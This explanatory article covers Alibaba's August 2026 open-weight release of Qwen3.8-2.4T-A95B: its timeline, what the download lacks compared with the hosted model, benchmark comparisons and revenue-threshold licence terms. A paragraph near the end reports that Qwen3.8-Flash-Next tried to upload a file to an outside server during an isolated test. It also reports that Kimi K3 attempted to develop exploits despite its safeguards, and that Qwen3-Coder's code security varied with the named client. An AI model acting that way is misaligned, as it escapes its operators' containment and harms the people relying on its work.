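# The open-weight release of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026

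## From paid access to published weights: July and August 2026

Qwen3.8-Max is a large language model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. Alibaba began selling access to it on 3 August 2026. On 12 August, the company's Qwen team published the weights of a text-only version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for anyone to download. This version has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. Alibaba had sold models under the "Max" label, its top tier, since 2024, and this was the first whose weights it published.

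### Weights, APIs and what "open" means

A language model is a very long calculation that gives a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are the words or pieces of words into which software cuts the text. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has about 248,000 candidates for the next token, according to Qwen's model card, the documentation page that accompanies the download. The software builds an answer one token at a time by picking a candidate, adding it to the text and running the whole calculation again.

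The calculation contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. At first they are arbitrary and the output is gibberish. Training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions become good. The final values are the model's weights, though people use "weights" and "parameters" almost interchangeably. The code that carries out the calculation is short by comparison, and much of it is public. The money spent on training pays for the weights, and anyone with the weight files and enough hardware can run the model.

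Qwen3.8-Max is a mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters to process each token. *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (祝, 2026), a Zhejiang Daily report on the launch, compared the model to a factory with 2,400 employees that sends the 95 best suited to each new job. The comparison is mostly apt, but the model makes a new selection for every token, many times within a single job. All the parameters must also stay loaded in memory, so the total still matters to anyone buying hardware.

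Most companies with a model this strong keep the files and sell access through an API (application programming interface). Customers send text to the company's servers, get text back and pay by the token. The company can change the model, raise the price or switch it off. Alibaba has already updated this one with Qwen3.8-Max-0902, a later snapshot with extra training for coding and office work, which TechNode described as available through Alibaba's own services and API. A downloaded copy stays as it was on the day of the download. Its holder can run it privately and train it further, but must supply the hardware.

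Qwen3.8-Max is an open-weight model, although much of the press coverage called it open source. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable text from which anyone can rebuild the program, under a licence that lets people use it for any purpose. Weights are closer to the finished program. People can run and modify them, but rebuilding them would require the training data and the training code, and Alibaba published neither. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article by the American education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Alibaba also released the weights under its own licence, which sets conditions for large businesses.

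### Two lines of Qwen models

Qwen was no newcomer to open weights. Tencent's technology news desk went through the history in 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* and found two separate lines almost from the start. In 2024, when Qwen described its first generation of models, it already distinguished a "large open-source model", Qwen-72B, from a large closed one. Later came Qwen-Max-0428, available only through Qwen's chat service and API. Qwen2.5-Max followed in 2025 on the same terms, and Qwen used its own Qwen2.5-72B as the open-weight model to compare it with. (DeepLearning.AI dates the Max line to January 2025. That fits Qwen2.5-Max but is too late for the line as a whole.)

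The smaller models went out for download in quick succession. In its news list on GitHub, a site where developers share code, Qwen records these releases for 2026:

| Date | Models published for download | Largest, total parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion |
| 24 February | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 35B-A3B and 27B | 122 billion |
| 2 March | Qwen3.5-9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B | 9 billion |
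| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion |
| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion |

Until August, Alibaba was becoming less open with its largest models. The Qwen3.5 generation included a fairly large open model, but the biggest open Qwen3.6 model was less than a tenth of that size. The list has no Qwen3.7 entry. Alibaba offered Qwen3.7-Max, the direct predecessor of Qwen3.8-Max, only as a service. In June, there was little reason from this record to expect that the next Max model would be available to download.

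SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) reports that the new model has about seven times more parameters than February's Qwen3.5 model. It has about six times as many based on Qwen's own figure of 397 billion for Qwen3.5.

### From preview to download

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Nusca (2026) judged in *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?*, a Fortune newsletter, that it drew more attention worldwide than any model since DeepSeek's R1.

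Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 three days later, on 19 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The company claimed that the model was second in the world, behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 (Feng, 2026, *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5*). It also promised to release the weights "soon" but gave no date. Customers could already try a preview version through Alibaba's subscription plan and its coding tools, Qoder and QoderWork.

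Little information was available at that point to check the claim against. Two days after the preview, Alibaba had still given no detailed information on the architecture, the training data, benchmark results or the release schedule, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). 董 noted in *阿里新旗舰模型Qwen3.8预览*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Alibaba had also not disclosed the number of active parameters or the licence terms. 凤凰网's *阿里Qwen3.8预览版上线，2.4T参数新模型发布倒计时* (2026), a report from the day of the preview, described the model as still changing from one day to the next.

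The full launch came on Monday 3 August, when Alibaba opened API access through Model Studio, a service of its cloud division, and scheduled the release of the weights for the following week (Alibaba, 2026). Quartz named QwenCloud, the Qwen team's own storefront, as the place to get the model. The promise to release the weights was now slightly more definite than in July. That day, noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026) recorded that Alibaba had named the two sites that would host the files but had not given an exact date or settled the licence.

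Those two sites were Hugging Face, an American company's library of models and datasets, and ModelScope, Alibaba's equivalent, which Qwen recommends to people who can't reach Hugging Face. On 12 August, within the promised week, Qwen released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on both sites, though without some features of the hosted service, such as image input. Two days later it added Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

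### Sorting out the dates

Published accounts disagree about both the launch and the release of the weights, and the disagreements have different causes.

Some accounts date the launch to 2 August and others to 3 August because of time zones. A Chinese report of the launch, *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布* (于, 2026), went online at 11:05 on 3 August, Beijing time, which was 23:05 on 2 August in New York and 20:05 in California. DeepLearning.AI uses the American date, and Alibaba dates its own announcement 3 August.

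The weights were announced on 12 August, not 13 August. DoNews' *阿里云开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B大模型权重* (2026), posted at 00:18 on 13 August, says the announcement appeared on ModelScope's official channel late on the night of the 12th. DoNews labels that item as machine-generated, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), published at 06:43 the same morning, also dates the announcement to "late last night", and Qwen's own list gives 12 August. Late evening in Beijing is afternoon in London and morning in New York, so the date was the 12th in all three places.

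The later date seems to come from journalists who wrote after midnight and used the new day's date. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) is timestamped 00:22 and dates the announcement to 13 August. It also gives 9.5 billion active parameters instead of 95 billion, so it was probably written in a hurry. Tencent's news desk also used the 13th.

A third date, 8 August, is harder to explain. It comes from Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs (the processors that run these models), in Spheron's *Qwen3.8 Max GPU Requirements* (2026). There are good reasons to doubt it:

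- On Monday 3 August Alibaba promised the weights for the next week. The 8th was the Saturday of the same week.
- Spheron first published its guide on 8 August, with file sizes that it had estimated from the parameter count. It put in the measured sizes later. That would be an odd way to proceed if the files had already been there to measure.

Spheron most likely used the date on which Qwen created the model's repository, the online folder that holds its files. Spheron checked the release details against Hugging Face's records on 20 October, and those records include each repository's creation date. A team can create a repository privately and make it public days later, so Qwen may well have created this one on 8 August and opened it on 12 August. This is a guess that neither Qwen nor Spheron has confirmed. Either way, Qwen's own record supports 12 August.

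### Kimi K3 was larger

In its launch announcement, Alibaba called Qwen3.8-Max its largest model to date, but Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B was never the largest open-weight model in the world. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with Qwen's 2.4 trillion. Xinhua's report on the launch, *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026), includes Moonshot's statement that K3 was the largest open model anywhere. Spheron agrees, and counts Qwen's release as the second open-weight model above 2 trillion parameters. K3 also has slightly more active parameters, 104 billion according to Nusca and 103 billion according to Tencent.

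Qwen's official files take up more disk space than K3's because Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in fewer bits. The difference may confuse people, but it doesn't mean Qwen has more parameters, the usual measure of a model's size.

The two models were close in quality. Alibaba said at the launch that Qwen3.8-Max slightly outperformed K3 on key benchmarks, but outside tests slightly favored K3. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently and combines nine tests into one index, gave K3 a score of 60 and Qwen3.8-Max 58, according to DeepLearning.AI. That put Alibaba's model second among those with open weights. In Arena's ranking for web development, where people vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote which, K3 had 1,675 points and Qwen3.8-Max had 1,667. The Qwen3.8-Max scores are all for the hosted model, so they are only indirect evidence about the downloadable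 version. On 14 August, the day of Qwen's 27B release, another Chinese lab, Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, which also scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index.

Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July but released its weights later. Tencent's news desk reports that they came out half a month before Qwen's, or around the end of July. If that is right, neither model was available for download when Alibaba made its promise on 19 July, and Alibaba was responding to K3's announcement rather than its release.

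### Why Alibaba opened the Max tier

Alibaba has said very little about why it released the weights. Its launch announcement mentions them only in half a sentence about when they would arrive. The model card comes closest to giving a motive. Qwen says there that the new generation follows the developer community's wide adoption of the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models, and notes that this is the first open release of a Max-class model. This presents the release as a continuation of what had already worked, but doesn't explain why the top tier stayed closed for two years and then opened.

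Everything beyond that is inference by outsiders, mostly about competition. DeepLearning.AI called the release a strategic shift and an answer to Kimi K3. It said Alibaba had kept its best models to itself while Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese labs took turns leading in open weights. The preview did come three days after K3, but nobody trains a model of 2.4 trillion parameters in three days, so K3 can't be the reason Qwen3.8-Max exists. It could have led Alibaba to hurry the preview, or influenced a decision about the weights that the company was already considering. Alibaba hasn't disclosed when it made that decision, so the theory is plausible but unconfirmed.

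Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot, so it gains something if K3 does well. 董 cites unnamed analysts who saw a contest within Alibaba's own portfolio for the title of largest open model. Competition may still have been a motive, since the Qwen team has its own reputation to look after, but it would be too simple to say that Alibaba had to stop Moonshot.

Tencent's news desk focused instead on what Alibaba kept. A company that publishes the weights of a reduced version and keeps the fuller one in its cloud still has something to sell. The article describes this as a common practice by now, citing another Chinese developer, MiniMax, which similarly held back parts of its H3 model. This is an inference about Alibaba's intentions, but it is based on evidence anyone can check. Qwen's model card refers readers who don't want to maintain their own machines to the paid service, lists what Qwen3.8-Max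 adds to the downloadable version, and recommends the API for easier integration. This convincingly explains how Alibaba could release weights without giving up its paid service, but not why it wanted to release them. The competition explanation probably has some merit there.

Alibaba's next Max release counts against the idea of a lasting change in strategy. Qwen4-Max became generally available through QwenCloud on 16 November 2026, after a limited preview that began on 11 November (TechNode, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*, 2026). It also has 2.4 trillion parameters, but Alibaba did not release its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. The contrast is fair if one counts models such as the large Qwen3.5 of February, but within the Max tier only Qwen3.8-Max had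 been released openly. According to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), Qwen's launch post did not mention releasing the Max weights and promised only the smaller Qwen4 models for download, as had been Qwen's practice before August.

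## What the download contains and what stayed with the hosted service

A developer who downloads Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B does not get everything that Alibaba sells as Qwen3.8-Max. On the model card, Qwen describes Qwen3.8-Max as the official version, "based on" the released weights but with more features. These are the differences it names:

| | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (download) | Qwen3.8-Max (hosted) |
| --- | --- | --- |
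| Input | Text only | Text, images and video |
| Reasoning before an answer | Always on, with three levels of effort | Optional |
| Context length | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 | 1 million tokens by default |
| Built-in tools | None | Alibaba's official tools |

Qwen ends its list of extras with "etc.", so there may be others. It also doesn't say whether the two versions use identical weights for text. "Based on" could mean that they do, or that the hosted model has had some extra training.

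### Reasoning and tools

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B always reasons, meaning that it writes out its working before its final answer, even for a trivial question. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or "xhigh" (the default). The sample code on the model card includes an on/off switch for reasoning, with an instruction to leave it on. Customers of the hosted model can turn reasoning off, which saves time and money on simple jobs such as sorting messages by topic.

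Artificial Analysis measured a wait of about 121 seconds on Alibaba's API before the first word of the answer from Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, compared with a median of 18 seconds for open-weight models of similar size. Other hosts of the model may be faster or slower.

The downloaded model can still use tools that the operator supplies, so the missing ones matter less than the table suggests. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software runs the search or the code and returns the result. The deployment guide for vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, includes a setting that turns this on (vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*). Alibaba's customers get some tools ready-made.

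### No vision weights

Qwen left the vision weights out of the repository. A model needs these weights to turn images into numbers its language layers can use, so no setting can restore image input. vLLM's developers checked the files and found no vision section in the configuration and no vision tensors (blocks of weights) in the index.

The download therefore lacks much of what Alibaba advertised. In its launch announcement, Alibaba said the hosted model could turn 100-hour livestreams into searchable knowledge bases, rebuild a website from a single screenshot and make a 3D interior from a floor plan. According to DeepLearning.AI, Alibaba also trained the model to check its own work visually, for example by looking at a web page after writing the code for it. The downloaded model can still write the code but can't do the visual check.

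Alibaba hasn't explained the omission. A technical obstacle seems unlikely, since DeepLearning.AI reports that the weights of the small Qwen3.8-27B include that model's full capabilities. The AI news site The Decoder also described Kimi K3 in a launch report as a multimodal model with open weights. Tencent's news desk offers a more plausible explanation, that Alibaba wanted to keep something to sell.

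### The download can reach a million tokens

The published files set a native context length of 262,144 tokens, but Qwen states on the model card that users can extend it to 1,010,000 tokens, and vLLM gives the command. The operator raises the limits on the length of text the server accepts and the number of positions in the model's configuration. This requires more memory but no additional weights. DeepLearning.AI made an understandable mistake when it wrote that the open version doesn't support the full million-token context window.

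Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and another 131,072 for the final answer. The reasoning allowance alone would fill the native context window and leave no room for the question, so anyone who follows the recommendation in full has to extend the context.

The model's performance at such lengths is less clear. In MRCR v2, one of the card's long-context tests, a model must pick the right item from several similar ones scattered through a long conversation. Qwen reports a strong score of 92.9, but at 256K tokens, which is within the native window. The card gives no score for a length close to a million tokens.

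### Alibaba's own benchmark scores

The card has a table of 31 benchmarks. Although the page belongs to the released weights, the column with the new model's scores is headed "Qwen3.8-Max". These four rows all concern coding:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
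| SWE-bench Pro | 67.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 56.6 | 21.6 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| PaperBench | 93.0 | 64.8 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 90.5 |

Terminal Bench consists of command-line tasks. SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE test software engineering on existing programs. In PaperBench, a model tries to reproduce machine-learning papers. Qwen used a lighter mode that grades the code without running the experiments, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the grading.

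Qwen3.8-Max improved greatly on Qwen3.7-Max, especially on DeepSWE. But the table gives mixed support to Alibaba's July claim that the model trailed only Fable 5. It also trailed Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and all three American models on DeepSWE, though it beat all three on PaperBench.

Qwen evidently thinks these scores apply to the download, since the results panel attached to the repository repeats the table's score of 43.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. That is a reasonable assumption for text-only tests. It is less safe for two of Qwen's tests in which the model builds web projects or draws graphics in code. A model that can look at its output has an advantage on those tests, and it is unclear from the card whether the hosted model did so.

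Comparisons between the columns need more care because Qwen did not test every model in the same way. An agent benchmark measures a model together with its harness, the software that lets the model run commands and read files. For Terminal Bench, Qwen ran its own model in Anthropic's Claude Code and averaged ten attempts. For the competitors, it used the best published scores, which came from Terminus 2 for the two Claude models and OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol. For DeepSWE, it tried two harnesses and reported the higher score.

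Such choices can change the ranking. On the card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports the same Terminal Bench score of 86.6 for Qwen3.8-Max but 88.0 for Fable 5, which puts Qwen's model 1.4 points behind Fable 5 instead of two points ahead. For SWE-bench Pro, Qwen corrected faulty tasks and retested every model on the corrected set, which is fair within the table but makes the scores hard to compare with those published elsewhere.

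Five of the 31 benchmarks are Alibaba's own: QwenSWEBench, QwenQoderBench, QwenReactBench, QwenSVGBench and CoWorkBench. Qwen3.8-Max comes first on none of them. Fable 5 leads four and GPT-5.6 Sol leads the other, which weakens the suspicion that Alibaba wrote the tests to suit its model. The better reason to discount these scores is that outsiders can't easily check them.

Alibaba also published demonstrations of long tasks, which The Decoder describes in detail. In one, Qwen3.8-Max spent 16 days building a command-line tool without human help. In another, it reduced a working encryption circuit design from 8,298 logic gates to 678 over about 500 rounds. The results are impressive, but each is a single example that Alibaba chose and ran on its own systems.

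### Independent tests of the hosted model

The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports a score of 56 for Qwen3.8-Max on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while DeepLearning.AI reports 58. Both are probably right, because the index changed between the two reports. Artificial Analysis evaluated the model on 5 August, soon after launch. The next day it released version 4.1.1 of the index, with better grading models and a newer version of one test, and said that scores had risen slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

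Other models' scores fit this explanation. Between the same two reports, Qwen3.7-Max rose from 46 to 47 and Kimi K3 from 57 to 60. Qwen3.8-Max itself did not improve in that time, and its gap to K3 widened from one point to two.

Alibaba charges less per token for Qwen3.8-Max than it did for Qwen3.7-Max, but the average cost of an index task more than doubled, from $0.53 to $1.14, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 cost $0.86 per task. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task, up from 14 for Qwen3.7-Max. Because the test sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step, about 4.6 times as many steps led to 15 times as many input tokens. People who run the weights themselves don't pay Alibaba's prices, but similar behavior would still use more GPU time.

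The extra work did help on that test, where Qwen3.8-Max gained 468 points and passed K3. But it scored two points lower than its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, on AA-LCR, which tests how well a model combines information from long texts, and ten points lower on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and penalizes wrong answers. It still answered about 31 percent of the Omniscience questions correctly, but its hallucination rate rose from 23 to 40 percent. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Out of 100 questions, Qwen3.8-Max got about 28 wrong, compared with about 16 for Qwen3.7-Max.

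Arena's rankings are also for the hosted model. Qwen3.8-Max placed fourth for web development and entered the Vision Arena in second place with 1,301 points, behind Fable 5 with 1,315 (DeepLearning.AI). The Vision Arena result doesn't apply to the download, which can't process images.

### A separate score for the released weights

Artificial Analysis later listed the released weights as a separate model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and gave it a score of 40 on version 4.3 of the index. That placed it fourth among open-weight models, behind GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash and ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

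The tests became much harder after the hosted model scored 58, so the download's lower score doesn't show that it is much weaker. In September, version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that top models had nearly mastered, and added tests of office work and long documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 then moved to a harder edition of Terminal Bench and replaced a test of banking requests on which Qwen3.8-Max had scored higher than any other model. Even Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 53 on version 4.3.

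| Index version | Version of Qwen tested | Score | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1 | Qwen3.8-Max | 56 | Kimi K3: 57 |
| 4.1.1 | Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | Kimi K3: 60 |
| 4.3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 40 | GLM-5.3 Flash: 42 |
| 5.0.2 | Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | 34 | Median of comparable models: 44 |

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who keeps a public gallery of model scores, records the date and index version of his data for this reason (Raschka). A fair comparison of the download with the hosted model would need scores for both on the same index version, and none of these four rows provides that comparison.

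### The September snapshot

On 2 September Alibaba updated the hosted model to Qwen3.8-Max-0902, the snapshot with extra training for coding and office work. Alibaba reported that the model's score in Arena's front-end coding ranking had risen by 22 points to 1,691, which put it first (TechNode). Alibaba also claimed that the model read charts and documents better, but its changelog had no new benchmark table, so customers couldn't tell how large the gains were (DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-Max-0902 for coding, agents and vision*).

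DataNorth noted at the time that Alibaba had not released the new snapshot's weights, and Alibaba doesn't appear to have released them since. At the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* still classed the snapshot as proprietary. The hosted model has therefore had training that the download lacks, in addition to the features in the first table. Results published for "Qwen3.8-Max" after 2 September may describe the newer snapshot, so they are a weaker guide to the released weights than results from August.

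The snapshot still used a lot of tokens, with 14.6 billion input tokens and 151 million output tokens over the whole of version 5.0.2 of the index. Artificial Analysis recorded an average of $10.03 and 43 minutes per task, while the median time for comparable models on the same tasks was about 12 minutes. The cost is about nine times the August figure at the same price per token, but the tasks are different, so this doesn't show that the model became less efficient.

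### What Alibaba did not publish

Besides the training data, Alibaba withheld the model's knowledge cutoff date and a full account of its training. It outlined one stage, reinforcement learning, in enough detail to be useful to other researchers but not to reproduce the model. In this stage, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Alibaba varied the length of the tasks, the complexity of the files and the harness, and it graded the results by running code, applying written criteria and having other agents inspect the work (DeepLearning.AI). As it added more training environments, an internal average across more than ten benchmarks rose from 0.474 to 0.725. Scores peaked at around 4,000 environments and then dipped slightly (The Decoder).

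Qwen released no technical report at launch and doesn't seem to have published one on this model since. The model card gives a blog post as the source to cite. Qwen published a similarly named report in August, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), but it covers a different design.

The card, as published in August, also contains no safety evaluation. Qwen gives no results on whether the model refuses dangerous requests, how much it could help with a cyberattack, or how easily users can get around its safeguards. These questions matter more for a download than for a hosted model, since Alibaba can't monitor or withdraw copies that other people run.

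No government evaluator appears to have published test results for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The most likely one to do so is the US government's AI testing body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It published its 2026 model tests as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had changed its name to CAISSI by early December. Its news list at that time had entries on the Chinese models GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but none on Qwen3.8 (NIST). It had also tested Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute and found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws (CAISI). The center may have tested Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B privately.

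Several outside findings about Qwen in the autumn concerned models other than Qwen3.8-Max. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment (Stan). The same month, Interpretic AI measured how often Qwen3.8-27B censored its answers to political questions in Chinese, and Hirundo found that the security of code written by Qwen3-Coder varied with the client named in the instructions. Both companies publish modified versions of Qwen models, so they have an interest in finding faults, and nobody had replicated either result by 1 November (*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, 2026). Qwen3.8-Max may well share the 27B model's censorship, since they belong to the same generation, but that would need its own test.

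Alibaba said more about safety when it launched Qwen4-Max in November. It said it had removed training data meant to improve cyberattack skills, kept data for defensive cybersecurity work, and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (Stan). Alibaba has not said how much of this, if any, it did for Qwen3.8.

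## The licence and its revenue thresholds

Anyone can download Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, but some large companies need Alibaba's permission before selling services based on it. These terms are in a custom licence for the model, the Qwen3.8-Max License. On GitHub, Qwen refers readers to the licence file that comes with the weights instead of summarizing the terms.

### The main terms

Published summaries of the licence describe four main provisions:

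- Everyone gets broad permission to use the weights for free, including in commercial products. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* compares the licence to the MIT license, a very short open-source licence that allows almost any use as long as people keep the copyright notice.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.
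- A company that runs a "Model as a Service" or "AI Work Assistant" business needs a separate licence if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months.
- The separate licence isn't necessary for internal use, and some single-purpose tools and tools unrelated to productivity don't count as work assistants, according to an August 2026 report by the technology news site eWeek.

The licence has no explicit geographic restrictions, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026).

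The 12 months can start at any time. A host that earned $51 million from July to the following June would pass the threshold even if it earned less than $50 million in both calendar years. Most businesses would reach the display rule's threshold much later, since $20 million a month is $240 million a year.

The summaries differ on whose revenue counts toward the $50 million. DeepLearning.AI refers to services "built on Qwen3.8-Max with revenue over $50 million annually", which seems to mean the service's own revenue. eWeek and Forkast refer to the aggregate revenue of the business, and Vercel, which offers the model through its AI gateway, mentions providers that earn more than $50 million. The threshold probably applies to the whole company's revenue, because Kimi K3's licence, the apparent template, explicitly counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates. On this reading, a company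 already above the threshold would need a licence before it earned anything from Qwen.

### Model services and work assistants

Qwen defined both kinds of business in the Qwen Community License 1.0, which it issued later in August with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The Qwen3.8-Max License may word its definitions differently, but the later ones are a useful guide because they cover the same two terms and fit eWeek's summary of the exclusions.

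Qwen's Community License defines "Model as a Service" as giving a third party access to a model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets the third party meaningfully control the inputs, parameters or training data. Selling access through an API is the usual example. A company that only passes requests to someone else's servers is not running such a service.

Forkast describes the August definition as covering access where the *provider* keeps control over inputs or parameters. This is probably a slip, since both the Community License and Kimi K3's licence refer to control by the customer. If Forkast were right, ordinary apps would count as model services, because almost every company that puts a model into an app controls some of the inputs.

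An "AI Work Assistant" is an independent product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work. Qwen gives two of Alibaba's own products, Qoder and QwenWork, as examples. The definition leaves out:

- single-purpose tools, such as a translator
- assistants for other fields, such as the shopping assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace
- assistants that are a feature of a product with a different main purpose

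This definition clearly covers a standalone coding agent and excludes a help feature in a photo editor. A word processor with a built-in assistant is harder to classify because its main purpose is office productivity, but perhaps not AI-assisted office productivity.

### Four examples

These examples assume that the August definitions match the later ones and that the whole company's revenue counts.

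A university can use the model for research and teaching without a separate licence because it doesn't run either kind of business. Many universities have revenue far above $50 million, so the threshold wouldn't exempt them. Publishing the model's answers in a paper would go beyond internal use, but that doesn't matter for an institution outside those businesses. This would change if the university's computing center sold API access to local companies.

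A bank of any size may also let its employees use the model to search documents or write code. If it adds a chatbot for customers to its banking app, the use is no longer internal, but the bank still wouldn't need a separate licence, because a banking chatbot is neither a model service nor a work assistant. A very popular app might have to display the model's name. The Community License also counts the businesses of affiliates, so the few banks in the same group as a cloud company might need permission for the chatbot.

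A start-up with $10 million in annual revenue that hosts the model for paying customers runs a model service, but its revenue is well below the threshold. It therefore needs no separate licence and doesn't have to display the model's name. Its revenue could grow almost fivefold before that changed. If a large company bought the start-up, it would probably be over the threshold immediately.

A large cloud company has to reach an agreement with Alibaba before it sells access to the model through its own API. This requirement probably doesn't apply if the company only rents out GPUs and a customer installs the weights on them, since the customer is then running the model, but the definition doesn't address this case directly.

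Hosts that use a converted copy of the weights may still be bound by Alibaba's terms. NVIDIA (2026) published a 4-bit version on 27 August. It describes this version as ready for commercial use and names its own Open Model Agreement as the governing terms, linking to Qwen's model card only as additional information. But the Community License and Kimi K3's licence both apply their conditions to derivative works. If the August licence does the same, a large host can't avoid the $50 million threshold by downloading NVIDIA's copy, unless NVIDIA negotiated different terms with Alibaba.

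### Kimi K3's licence and the Reuters report

The terms resemble those that Moonshot had developed for its Kimi models over the previous year. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT license with one added paragraph. The paragraph required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". Alibaba chose the same thresholds a year later.

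Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 under a stricter licence, which kept the display rule and added a second rule for companies with a model service. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement before using K3 "for any commercial purpose", which is broader than hosting. Both rules exempt internal use and use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners.

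Reuters reported on 7 August, five days before Qwen released the model's weights, that Alibaba planned to ask major users for a share of the revenue they made from the model. The story, which the Deccan Chronicle also ran as *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*, cited two unnamed people familiar with the plans, who said that Alibaba was still discussing the percentage. Until then, Alibaba had let customers run most of its open models in their own data centers without paying.

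One of the two people said that Moonshot asked for up to 30 percent. The figure comes only from this anonymous source, as the K3 licence requires an agreement but doesn't mention revenue sharing. The evidence that such deals exist is stronger. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, disclosed a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot in a regulatory filing, but not the percentage. The head of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot but wouldn't discuss the details.

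The published licence confirmed the main part of the Reuters story, that large hosts have to negotiate. Alibaba doesn't appear to have announced a standard rate, so large hosts may pay different amounts, and outsiders can't tell how much the licence adds to those hosts' costs.

### Apache 2.0 for one model, stricter terms for another

The smaller Qwen3.8-27B uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no revenue limits. A cloud company of any size can sell access to the 27B model without asking Alibaba. People who redistribute the weights have to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the contributors' relevant patents, which the Kimi K3 and Qwen Community licences don't mention.

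Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came out later in August under the strictest terms of the three. The licence text a user posted in the model's discussion section on Hugging Face has no $50 million threshold, so any company that runs a model service or sells a work assistant must get a licence from Qwen before using the model commercially. A start-up with $10 million in revenue could host the 2.4-trillion-parameter model freely but would need permission for this much smaller one.

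| | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Qwen3.8-Max License | Kimi K3 License | Qwen Community License 1.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Must a model service get a separate agreement? | Above $50 million in 12 months | Above $20 million in 12 months | Always | No |
| Must a coding or office assistant? | Above $50 million in 12 months | Only if the company or an affiliate also runs a model service and exceeds $20 million | Always | No |
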